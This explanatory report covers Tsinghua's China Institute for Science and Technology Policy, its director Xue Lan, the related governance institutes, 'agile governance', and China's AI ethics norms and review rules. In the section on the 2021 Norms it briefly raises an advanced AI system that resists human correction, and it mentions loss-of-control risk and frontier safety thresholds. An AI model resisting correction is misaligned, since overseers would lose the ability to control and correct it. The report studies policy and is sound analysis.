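# Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy and its role in AI governance

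## What is the institute, and how is it connected to Tsinghua's other AI bodies?

The China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP) is a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that studies how governments steer science, technology and innovation. Its director is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs a national committee on AI governance linked to China's Ministry of Science and Technology ("the expert committee"). People who follow Chinese AI policy mostly come across CISTP when they encounter Xue or his deputy, Liang Zheng, in another role and see it listed among their affiliations. CISTP is older and broader than I-AIIG, but I-AIIG runs most of the AI forums and foreign partnerships.

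### A science policy centre

CISTP opened in 2003 as a university research centre, with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology. It is part of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, which says the institute has a little over ten dedicated researchers and more than 40 research fellows. In its early work, CISTP contributed to research for the national medium- and long-term plan for science and technology, a similar plan for education, and the revision of the Law on Science and Technology Progress. It also worked on a study of China's innovation policies with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. In 2018, a ranking from Zhejiang University of Technology placed it first among university think tanks on science and technology, and 21st among university think tanks of all kinds.

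The centre's English page lists four research areas, none of which mentions AI: the globalisation of research, national innovation systems, the tools of science policy, and education policy. AI appears on the page only in the list of Xue's outside posts. This is weak evidence about what CISTP does today, since the page is out of date in at least one other respect (it lists two lectures by Xue to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, when he has given three). But it does show that CISTP's researchers already studied innovation policy when they took up AI as a new case.

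The occasion was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan is best known for its aim to make China the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that it also set a timetable for rules. China was to have the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020; the beginnings of a body of AI law, and the capacity to assess and control AI security, by 2025; and more comprehensive versions of both by 2030. The content of those norms and laws still had to be worked out.

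The Ministry of Science and Technology, CISTP's original backer, did the early part of that job. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank in Washington, the ministry played a large role in the 2017 plan, then set up committees and issued high-level principles on AI ethics and governance. Xue became chair of the expert committee, and in April 2020 Tsinghua approved I-AIIG with Xue as its head. CISTP thus seems to have come to work on AI more through the ministry and Xue, its director, than through any change in its stated programme.

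CISTP's programme now includes AI governance. In June 2026 its 135th academic seminar was given by Laura Chaqués Bonafont, a political scientist at the University of Barcelona who had studied 142 AI governance organisations across the European Union's 27 member states. According to CISTP's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she applied an old science policy question to AI, asking how states organise the expertise they need to govern it and why they do so differently.

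### Xue Lan

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University as an assistant professor, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he helped run the policy school, first as associate dean and then as executive associate dean. *Lan XUE* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), dates his deanship from 2008. He then became dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's graduate college for an international student body, and still held that post in October 2026, when he published *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), an article on the state of global AI governance.

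His fields are innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He comes to AI as a scholar of government, with a regulator's problems in mind. This helps explain why he and his colleagues write so much about "agile governance", the idea of regulating a fast-changing technology through quick, limited and revisable measures.

Xue Lan is a counsellor of the State Council, and chair of the expert committee and a member of the standing committee of the national association for science and technology, according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*. He also helps to lead the group that evaluates public administration as a university discipline. He is an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He has sat on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration and on the first leadership panel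 of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. In May 2026 he joined a discussion on Capitol Hill about the risks of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the discussion, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026).

Xue is one of the few people who hold both a government advisory chair in Beijing and a fellowship in Washington. This makes him useful to both sides, but it also makes it hard to tell which role he is speaking in.

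### How a university institute advises the state

China has more than 1,900 think tanks. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, sorts them by their distance from the party-state. Official think tanks are units of the government or the party. Civil ones register as private organisations and have the least effect on policy. University institutes such as CISTP and I-AIIG are "semi-official" and fall in between. They have more say over their research than a ministry's in-house unit, but they answer to a parent university, whose party committee can veto their activities.

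Institutes like CISTP advise the government in several ways. The most straightforward is the commissioned study, such as CISTP's work on the national science plan. I-AIIG groups the projects on its Chinese website into those for government, those for companies and those it started itself.

A second route is the internal report, or *neican*, a policy paper that scholars, officials or journalists write for leaders only. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* says such papers are attractive because they need not climb the bureaucracy level by level. A group of national think tanks that the party's publicity department set up in 2015 sent reports directly to the General Office of the party's Central Committee, according to an interview in Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter*. A leader who finds a paper interesting may write a comment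 on it, a *pishi*, to approve an idea, ask for more work or order a ministry to act. MERICS gives a Tsinghua example from outside CISTP, the economist Hu Angang, who explained United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership. Some of this work is said to have won the approval of Li Keqiang, then premier.

Institutes compete for these comments, which outsiders cannot see. CISTP says on its own page that central and Beijing municipal leaders have commended its recommendations, probably referring to comments of this kind, but it names neither the papers nor the leaders, so readers cannot check what the commendations were for.

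Xue's seat on the expert committee and his post as State Council counsellor give him standing access that does not depend on any one paper. A Carnegie Endowment study found that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that has led work on most of the binding AI rules, often uses experts from other ministries' think tanks when drafting. The study also names Xue and Liang among the scholars who stand out in China's AI debate, and credits I-AIIG with "sophisticated reports" on how other countries govern algorithms.

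Xue has also lectured at the Politburo's study sessions, where an outside academic or a government expert leads a discussion on a chosen topic, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Xue spoke on science and technology policy in 2003 and on emerging industries in 2011, and the Tsinghua SDG Institute records a third lecture since then. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, organised the 2011 session and gave Xue's team materials and guidance. The team also held several rounds of discussion with officials, as Xue recalled to the Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management. The 2011 lecture was a sign of trust in Xue, but it was only partly his own advice because the commission helped prepare it.

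The institute and Tsinghua's other AI bodies work within political limits that have tightened. Since 2013 the leadership has pressed think tanks to serve the party's programme at home and carry its message abroad, and MERICS judges independent and critical policy research to be nearly impossible. The Carnegie Endowment is somewhat more positive about the debate over AI rules, which it found "unusually lively and open" in 2023 because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had yet spent decades defending its authority over them. The two accounts are compatible, because scholars at Tsinghua can debate how to regulate a chatbot but not whether the party should control what it says.

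### The Institute for AI International Governance

I-AIIG is a university-level institute, while CISTP belongs to the policy school, but the two share people. I-AIIG's official aims are to raise Tsinghua's academic standing and "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, chairs its academic committee. Its partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the United Nations Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology.

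Liang Zheng is the scholar who most clearly links the two institutes. He is a full professor at Tsinghua's policy school, vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of CISTP, according to I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*. Other sources give different titles, and Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*, for example, lists him as an associate professor. An economist with a doctorate from Nankai University, he worked on research for the national science plan and on intellectual property and technical standards before AI became his main public subject. From 2015 to 2018 he belonged to the expert group for the China-US innovation dialogue. His recent work at I-AIIG includes a series of studies on how China uses AI in schools, finance, government services and transport.

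Xiao Qian, another vice dean of I-AIIG, works on relations with other countries, especially the United States. Zhu Xufeng, the current dean of the policy school, launched a framework in July 2026 for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The framework covers how to assess agents' capabilities and classify the threats they pose. Wang Jingyu, an economist with posts at both the policy school and I-AIIG, compares the AI rules of different countries, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Jingyu Wang* (2025). Dai Yixin, a professor at the policy school and a deputy director of CISTP, hosted the June 2026 seminar.

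I-AIIG's main regular event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, a yearly conference for academics, officials, companies and UN bodies. It has recently been held abroad. The National University of Singapore held the 2024 edition with Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to its *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*. The three universities joined the University of Melbourne to host the next one there on 26–28 November 2025, under the title "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?" The nearly 100 experts who took part came from the host universities' own countries and from Britain, New Zealand and the United States, according to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025*.

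Xue moderated the opening debate in Melbourne. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, warned of accidents "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl" if developers keep deploying systems they do not understand. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) reports that he offered three ways forward: rules for AI products, oversight of high-risk systems similar to that for medicines and nuclear power, or a redesign of AI so that people can verify its behaviour. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese technology laboratory, instead presented the government's August 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore complained that companies welcome regulation in public but resist it when someone proposes a concrete rule.

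The rest of the programme was broader and milder. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists seven panels. One was about collective action on AI safety, with Chen Tianhao of the policy school among its speakers, and another was about technical methods for responsible AI. The other five covered universities, AI literacy, industry, human development and languages with little training data. Speakers also came from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Judging by this agenda, the forum is a place for a Chinese institute to keep up a wide circle of foreign contacts rather than a specialist meeting on frontier AI.

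I-AIIG organises a forum each summer at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that more than 300 people attended the July 2026 forum, where Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries.

I-AIIG also hosts a hub of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's network of 13 research institutes. A hub is a formal partnership that lets an outside university do research and training on UN priorities. This one came from a memorandum between UNU and Tsinghua and focuses on ethical and responsible AI. I-AIIG's *UNU HUB* lists risk monitoring, methods for ethical evaluation, and training for policymakers and young leaders, with an emphasis on developing countries. Liang coordinates the hub with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. I-AIIG can use the UN's name in its work with poorer countries,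 but the hub gives it no power to set UN policy.

### The neighbours

Tsinghua has several other bodies with similar names, and reports in English often run them together.

The Center for International Security and Strategy is a foreign policy think tank whose best-known figure is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. It treats AI mainly as a matter of security and relations with the United States. It overlaps with I-AIIG through Xiao Qian, who is a vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of the security centre. Xiao's 2024 China-US Focus article on cooperation between the two countries gave only the security centre's name, so readers could easily miss the connection to I-AIIG.

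The Institute for AI Industry Research develops AI technology and works with companies. Its dean is Zhang Yaqin, a former Microsoft executive. Zhang and Xue have appeared at the same events, including a session on AI governance in Beijing in March 2024 (China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*, 2024). They are only colleagues at the same university, and Zhang does not speak for CISTP or I-AIIG on AI risk.

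Tsinghua has separate bodies for technical AI research and teaching. These are the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the newer College of AI, which covers basic theory and the use of AI in other disciplines. People's Daily Online reported that the college's first dean was Andrew Yao, who also chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. The technical institute also supports the policy school's Center for AI Governance. Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management's *Center for AI Governance* (2024) describes a centre for the ethics, culture and social study of AI, which Beijing's education commission approved. The centre is separate from CISTP, which is in the same school, and from I-AIIG, which has a similar name.

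The Brookings-Tsinghua Center was a joint venture between Brookings and the policy school for research on Chinese public policy in general. Xue was a dean at the school and is a Brookings fellow, so his name appears alongside the centre's, but his fellowship is with Brookings itself.

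## What have its scholars argued about developing and governing AI?

In mid-2018, a year after the State Council issued its AI plan, CISTP published the *China AI Development Report 2018*, which measured China against other countries. It covered technology, markets, policy and social impact, according to *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), Schwarzman College's notice for the launch of the English edition that September. The report's figures are now out of date, but they show what CISTP's researchers thought China lacked, and some of Xue's later arguments start from the same worries.

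One headline figure was that Chinese companies had attracted 60 per cent of the world's investment in AI from 2013 to the first quarter of 2018, as Deng (2018) reported in *China's AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*. For 2017 alone the share was about 70 per cent, or $27.7 billion out of $39.5 billion. China led that year because its deals were larger. It had only 369 of the year's 1,208 deals, according to China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* (2018), so the average Chinese deal was worth about $75 million, compared with about $14 million elsewhere.

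CISTP also ranked China first in research papers and patents. Chinese researchers published 369,588 AI papers between 1997 and 2017, and American researchers published 327,034. China was only slightly ahead of the United States and Japan in patents, according to China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*. Most of China's filings came from universities and research institutes, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were well behind IBM, Microsoft and Samsung. CISTP concluded that China was strong in applications but weak in hardware, algorithms and original basic research. It advised the government to spend more on basic research, make companies the main force in innovation, and help write international norms on AI risk and ethics.

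### How the measure changes the ranking

In the report, CISTP put the number of AI researchers worldwide at 204,575 at the end of 2017. The United States had the most, with 28,536 (13.9 per cent), followed by China with 18,232 (8.9 per cent) and India with 17,384. By this count, China had nearly two-thirds as many AI researchers as the United States, though the comparison depends heavily on what one counts.

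CISTP then counted only top researchers, using the H-index, a score that combines how much a person has published with how often others cite it. Someone with an H-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. According to Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* (2018), fewer than 1,000 people in China scored high enough, about one fifth of the US number. Counting all AI researchers, the United States had between six and seven times as many per head as China.

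A ministry that wants to staff thousands of companies will care most about the total, while a laboratory trying to invent a new method will care more about the top group. But the H-index favors researchers with long careers because citations take years to build up, so it probably undervalued a Chinese research community that had grown fast and recently.

Citation counts raise similar problems. CISTP counted 2,349 highly cited papers from China and 2,241 from the United States. Cady and Etzioni (2019), of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, found in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that the United States was still ahead, with 29 per cent of the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2018 against China's 26.5 per cent. They pointed out that the Tsinghua team had counted only AI papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations across all of computer science, so citation habits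 elsewhere in the field could affect the result. They were also unsure of the details of the team's method. Their own method was rough too, since it treated any institution with a .com or .edu website as American.

The comparison between China and the United States was still mixed in 2026. China leads in papers, citations and patent grants, while the United States leads in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but from 2010 onwards American patents drew 52 per cent of the citations in later patents and Chinese patents 30 per cent. The ranking on investment has reversed, and the United States now leads. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI there in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, as The Next Web (2026) reported, although these figures exclude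 state funds.

Sources differ on which country has the most AI researchers. China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* attributes the same comparison to Digital Science, and adds that nearly 70 per cent of researchers with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but its dataset excludes China.

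In a speech in April 2024, Xue warned against judging China's progress by its number of models. China then had more than 130 large language models, but many were foreign open-source models in a new "shell" (Geopolitechs, 2024). He thought the gap with the United States had widened, and he blamed American limits on chip sales, poor data and impatient investors. He was speaking before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its open models in early 2025. He said China needed, among other things, fair competition between private, state and foreign companies, more openness to foreign talent, and agile and predictable governance. Xue therefore sees good regulation as one condition for a strong AI industry, which is why he worries as much about slow rules as about missing ones.

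### What agile governance means

Agile governance is a response to what scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. In June 2026, Xue told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* that the problem had become so acute because AI differs even from other new technologies. He said frontier models change every few months or even weeks, and AI reaches into almost every part of life, whereas biotechnology affects only certain sectors.

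Agile governance was in international use as an idea before Xue applied it to AI. In April 2018 the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* defined it as policymaking that is "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" and no longer done by governments alone. Xue and Zhao Jing took up the idea in a 2019 article. The Forum's definition is mostly about who takes part and what values they serve, while Xue puts more weight on speed. His version has three elements.

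The first is to accept incomplete rules. Xue told Kuo that a regulator normally studies a problem until no gaps are left, drafts a comprehensive rule, and then takes it through review by experts and stakeholders, by which time the technology has changed. Xue advises regulators to act quickly instead, without trying to be comprehensive or accurate about everything.

The second element is to treat companies as partners. In the usual "cat and mouse" game of regulation, companies try to evade the rules and officials try to catch them. Xue argued in 2024 that this works badly for AI because each side is missing information. Officials may not know what risks a new system brings, and companies may not know which risks worry officials. If they talk early, a company can fix a problem before it builds a product around it.

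The third argument is for using light tools first. Xue has suggested that AI companies learn from how civil aviation and nuclear power regulate themselves, according to Geopolitechs. Airlines and nuclear operators check one another's safety practices, but they also need state licences to operate, so the comparison supports self-regulation more as an addition to binding rules than as a substitute for them.

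Light regulatory tools do not suit every risk, and in a later article Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao matched types of AI risk to regulatory tools. China's rules on synthetic media are an example of such matching. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, reviewed them in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). When software began to produce convincing fake images, voices and videos, the main risk was deception, and in 2022 regulators responded by requiring labels. They made the company that offers the service responsible for labelling, because it stands between the supplier of the technology and the user, and also required it to detect and correct misinformation. In 2025 they added more detailed labelling rules and national standards.

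AI companions pose a different risk. A lonely user may become dependent on a chatbot even while knowing that it is a machine, so a label solves only part of the problem. The interim rules of 2026 therefore require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to give extra protection to vulnerable groups such as children and older people. For both synthetic media and AI companions, regulators wrote a narrow rule for a harm they could already see, and they addressed synthetic media again three years later.

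### Where the idea runs into trouble

Zhang Linghan praises China's rules for dealing with concrete risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This habit of waiting for visible harm is sensible when the harm is a fake video, which regulators can correct and learn from, but it is a poor way to handle a risk whose first instance might be a catastrophe. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems instead of catastrophic risks. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, a developer might test whether a model makes it easier to obtain harmful biological agents, and have stronger protections ready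 in case it does.

Such policies need not conflict with agile governance, since a developer can revise the tests and thresholds as models change. But they require people to agree on what to do before anything has gone wrong. Xue has long listed loss of control among AI's risks, so he has reason to accept this addition. The State Council seems to want a similar combination. Its white paper on national security, which Zhang and colleagues quote, calls for "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new technologies.

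In their 2021 crackdown on technology companies, the Chinese authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Kuo's programme with Xue asked whether this was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". The crackdown was fast, but it did not meet the other two conditions in Xue's definition, because the state did not act as a partner or begin with light tools. It is therefore weak evidence against agile governance as Xue defines it, but it shows that a government can adopt the speed of agile governance without its restraint.

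In 2024, Xue said that investors think short-term partly because they worry about unstable policy towards China's capital market. His call for governance to be predictable as well as agile seems to accept that sudden changes are harmful. Predictability and agility are hard to combine even in calm times, because a company that plans several years ahead must guess what an "interim" rule will become. Regulators could reduce this tension by keeping the procedure stable while the content of the rules changes, for instance by fixing review dates and giving notice before new duties apply. Companies would then know when a rule might change and how they could object.

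A regulator who works closely with companies to learn about the risks they create may come to see those risks as the companies do. Xue's point about missing information explains why the two sides need to talk, but not how to prevent this. The danger is a real one because companies resist concrete rules, as Simon Chesterman complained in Melbourne.

In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) identifies six groups involved in Chinese AI policy. Zhu finds that their interests converge on building up the country's AI, compete over what responsible AI should mean, and collide over the governance of generative AI. The groups can therefore work together most easily when they all want growth, and least easily when a rule would cost one of them money. Zhu concludes that whether the agile approach can last depends on trust between the groups. The Chinese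 state has shown that it can overrule its largest companies, which makes outright capture of regulators by companies less likely than in many countries. But the state also wants those companies to succeed, which gives officials a reason to regulate them lightly.

Kuo also asked whether other political systems could use the approach. The general idea seems usable elsewhere, since the World Economic Forum's paper was written for governments everywhere. Xue's first element is harder to adopt. The steps he finds too slow for AI include stakeholder review and due process, which in a democracy let people who would lose from a rule object to it. A legislature cannot simply skip that debate, but it can still give a regulator power to issue temporary rules or let companies try out a product under supervision.

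Xue gives a similar example from a research trip to the United States. Officials at the California Public Utilities Commission told him that self-driving technology was ready for use and well suited to long-haul lorries. They still did not expect it to spread quickly, because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it, an obstacle that faster regulation would not have removed.

### Whether China needs a comprehensive AI law

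The 2017 plan called for China to have the beginnings of a body of AI law by 2025. By April 2026, it had separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labelling and AI companions, but no single AI law. The October 2025 update of the Cybersecurity Law also added more general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight, according to Zhang and colleagues.

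Agile governance gives a reason not to rush a comprehensive AI law. If a comprehensive rule for AI is out of date by the time it is finished, a comprehensive law will be even more so, because a legislature cannot amend a law as easily as a ministry can replace interim measures. Separate rules also let regulators find out which duties work before applying them to everyone. Zhang Linghan emphasizes these advantages but regards the present rules as a stage on the way to a "more comprehensive, higher-level" legal framework. Zhang favors narrow rules now and a broader law once the technology has matured.

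The argument for a broader law is that some questions arise in more than one application. Xue's 2026 list of the institutions AI needs includes rules on who owns data and who is liable when a medical system or a self-driving car fails. If a regulator answered these questions separately for each product, a hospital and a carmaker might face different principles for the same kind of failure.

A long statute with detailed technical duties would have all the faults that Xue finds in ordinary regulation. Xue's premises fit reasonably well with a short law that settles liability and the powers of each regulator, which change slowly, and leaves testing and labelling to rules that officials can revise.

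### Institutions and public trust

Xue's most recent argument, in a speech that Tsinghua published in July 2026, is broader. He said that AI had entered its "second half", in which the main task is to put the technology to use. He argued against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Its current form is the belief that better models will bring economic growth and social progress more or less by themselves.

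His main example, in the translation by Pekingnology, is the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys for the rich, and most people still used horses. Cars became transport for ordinary people between about 1910 and 1945. Ford cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $300, but governments also built roads. Petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws followed. After the Second World War, cars in turn reshaped American cities by letting families move to the suburbs. Xue compares today's language models to the engines of the first cars, which were necessary but could do little without the rest of the system.

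Xue argues that AI needs three kinds of support. The first is physical and consists of chips, data centres, networks and electricity, on which China and the United States already spend heavily. The second is institutional and includes liability rules, audits, certification and supervised trials. He cites medical imaging, where reports suggested several years ago that AI could read scans more accurately than doctors, but it is still hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. The third is organisational and cultural. He argues that a company will gain little by adding AI to its existing way of working, and that it has to redesign the work while leaving the final decisions to people.

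Public trust belongs to this third kind, and Xue thinks China has an advantage in it. International surveys find that people in China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates view AI relatively favourably. A Chinese survey of scientific literacy also found broad optimism, though educated people and those in digital jobs knew more about AI and were more positive. Older people were less familiar with it but still hopeful. Xue wants AI education for the whole population to narrow these differences.

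The car example supports Xue's claim that institutions matter, but it fits poorly with his argument about speed. Societies had decades to work out traffic law while cars improved slowly, whereas Xue argues for agile governance because AI does not allow that much time. He also gives little evidence that AI has so far disappointed. He refers to consulting firms' reports of poor returns without giving figures, and early returns would be expected to be low if companies were still reorganising. The surveys are also limited because they record what people hope AI will do for them in health, education and transport. The kind of trust Xue has in mind must also survive accidents, which will depend partly on whether people who are harmed can find out what happened and get compensation.

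Xue accepts that capable models are essential, but argues that countries with similar models can get very different results from them. He argues that the long-term advantage will go to those that combine computing power with good rules for data, adaptable organisations and public trust. This is similar to a concern in CISTP's 2018 report, which found that many research results in China's universities had never reached the market.

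## How much has it shaped Chinese AI policy?

Agile governance and human control of AI both appear in official Chinese documents, and Xue chaired the committee that issued two of those documents. The evidence that the committee's texts changed China's binding rules is weaker and consists mostly of similar wording in later documents. Outside analysts think I-AIIG, Xue and Liang matter in the policy debate but do not credit them with particular clauses. CISTP rarely appears by name in this evidence.

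### The expert committee

According to Xue, its chair, the Ministry of Science and Technology established the expert committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the committee's first document, reports this account. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) dates the founding to February. In its announcement, the committee said it was founded by the office that promotes the 2017 AI plan. The ministry led that plan, so the two accounts of who founded the committee probably describe the same decision.

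The committee began with seven members, and Xue was the only one from Tsinghua. Four came from Peking University, Shanghai University, the East China University of Political Science and Law, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two worked for the online retailer JD.com and the AI company Megvii. The committee's documents are therefore the joint work of several institutions, not publications of CISTP or I-AIIG.

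The committee can publish guidance, which has some official standing because the ministry posts it on its website. But the guidance creates no offences or penalties, so a company that ignores it breaks the law only if another rule imposes the same duty.

### The 2019 Principles

The committee's main task for 2019 was to draft the Governance Principles for New Generation AI. It asked for suggestions online, held several rounds of expert discussion and consulted more widely before publishing the text on 17 June. The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. The committee did not say which members wrote which parts.

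The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Most are general. Under safety and controllability, for example, the committee called for AI systems to gradually become easier to audit, supervise and trace, but it set no deadline and assigned no agency to check.

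Under agile governance, the committee wanted risks found and resolved promptly while AI continues to develop. It also called for continued research on the risks of more advanced AI, so its version of the idea went beyond reacting to visible harm. Agile governance is the clearest case of an idea Xue worked on entering an official text, since his article with Zhao Jing appeared in the same year. But the idea was not his alone, and as chair he was well placed to include it.

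Other Chinese groups were writing similar documents. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published its own principles on 28 May, and an industry alliance had released a draft pledge on self-discipline three days later. If a later regulation mentions fairness or privacy, the idea could have come from any of these texts, or from abroad.

### The 2021 Norms

The committee published its second document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. It said the Norms spelled out the 2019 Principles in more detail. The Norms set six basic requirements for everyone and 18 specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

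The best-known requirement is that AI must always remain under human control. People should have full power to make their own decisions, and they should be able to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. Suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI, give them a simple way to opt out, and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system when something goes wrong. These duties mostly concern ordinary products and their users. The general requirement of human control is broad enough to cover an advanced system that resists correction, but the committee did not explain how to test for such resistance.

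The committee lists agile governance again as a duty of those who manage AI, saying they should keep improving their methods, stay realistic and avoid chasing quick results. This wording is noticeably more cautious than Xue's own argument for acting fast with incomplete rules.

In an interview at the forum, Xue said that small problems with a new technology can build up until the whole of society opposes it, and that the Norms would give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide. His role as the committee's chair and public voice is therefore documented. The ministry described the drafting as research, concentrated writing and consultation, but did not name the drafters.

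The committee kept the job of interpreting the Norms and guiding their use. Government departments, companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules based on them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the Norms include no means of enforcement and no punishments.

### How ethics review became compulsory

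Enforceable duties came through separate documents on science and technology ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft of the first in July 2021, according to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. In March 2022, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version, which covered AI alongside life sciences and medicine.

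The ministry's draft came out two months before the committee's Norms, so it cannot have been based on them, though it could have drawn on the 2019 Principles. According to China Daily, Xiangli Bin, then a vice-minister of science and technology, said that experts in science, ethics and law had developed the principles in the 2022 document after long research. That description would fit members of Xue's committee, but also many other people.

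In 2023 the ministry and nine other bodies turned the opinions into a procedure, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 December 2023. A university, company or other organisation that does ethically sensitive AI work must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including specialists in the technology, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, and members from outside the organisation.

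The head of a project first assesses its ethical risks. If the project falls within the measures, the head applies to the review committee with a research plan, an account of the risks, an emergency plan, and details of funding and conflicts of interest. At least five committee members meet to weigh the risks against the benefits. For an AI project, they also check how the team handles data and whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

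The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and a new review, or reject it. Any decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, and the applicant can appeal to the same committee. Two members can handle a low-risk case under a simpler procedure. In an emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours.

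Projects on the ministry's list also need a second review by experts from outside the organisation. The list includes three kinds of AI work: systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. A provincial authority or the relevant national ministry appoints at least five experts, and two-thirds of them must agree. After approval, the organisation's own committee checks listed projects at least every six months and other projects at least every 12 months. It can suspend or stop the work if the risks change.

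In April 2026 ten government departments issued a version specifically for AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The basic procedure is the same, but applicants must also describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. Reviewers must check whether users can control and intervene in the system's basic operation, and whether its records are good enough to trace responsibility. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review, but the same centre cannot provide both the first review and the second opinion on a project.

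An AI service may not need the second opinion if it already has to go through registration or approval that includes an ethics check. The 2026 measures also contain no penalties of their own. Authorities have to punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress (SESEC, *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, 2026).

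Two principles in the 2026 text do point back to Xue's committee. The 2023 measures listed five general ethical principles: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, control of risk, and openness. The AI version keeps these and adds two more: protecting privacy and security, and making AI controllable and trustworthy. In translation, the two additions are almost the same as two of the six headings in the 2021 Norms.

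But this is only a resemblance. The 2026 measures cite the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis, and mention neither the Norms nor the Principles. The demand for control is also older than the committee. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping said China must make AI safe, reliable and controllable. The drafters in 2026 could have borrowed from the Norms, or they and the committee could both have followed Xi.

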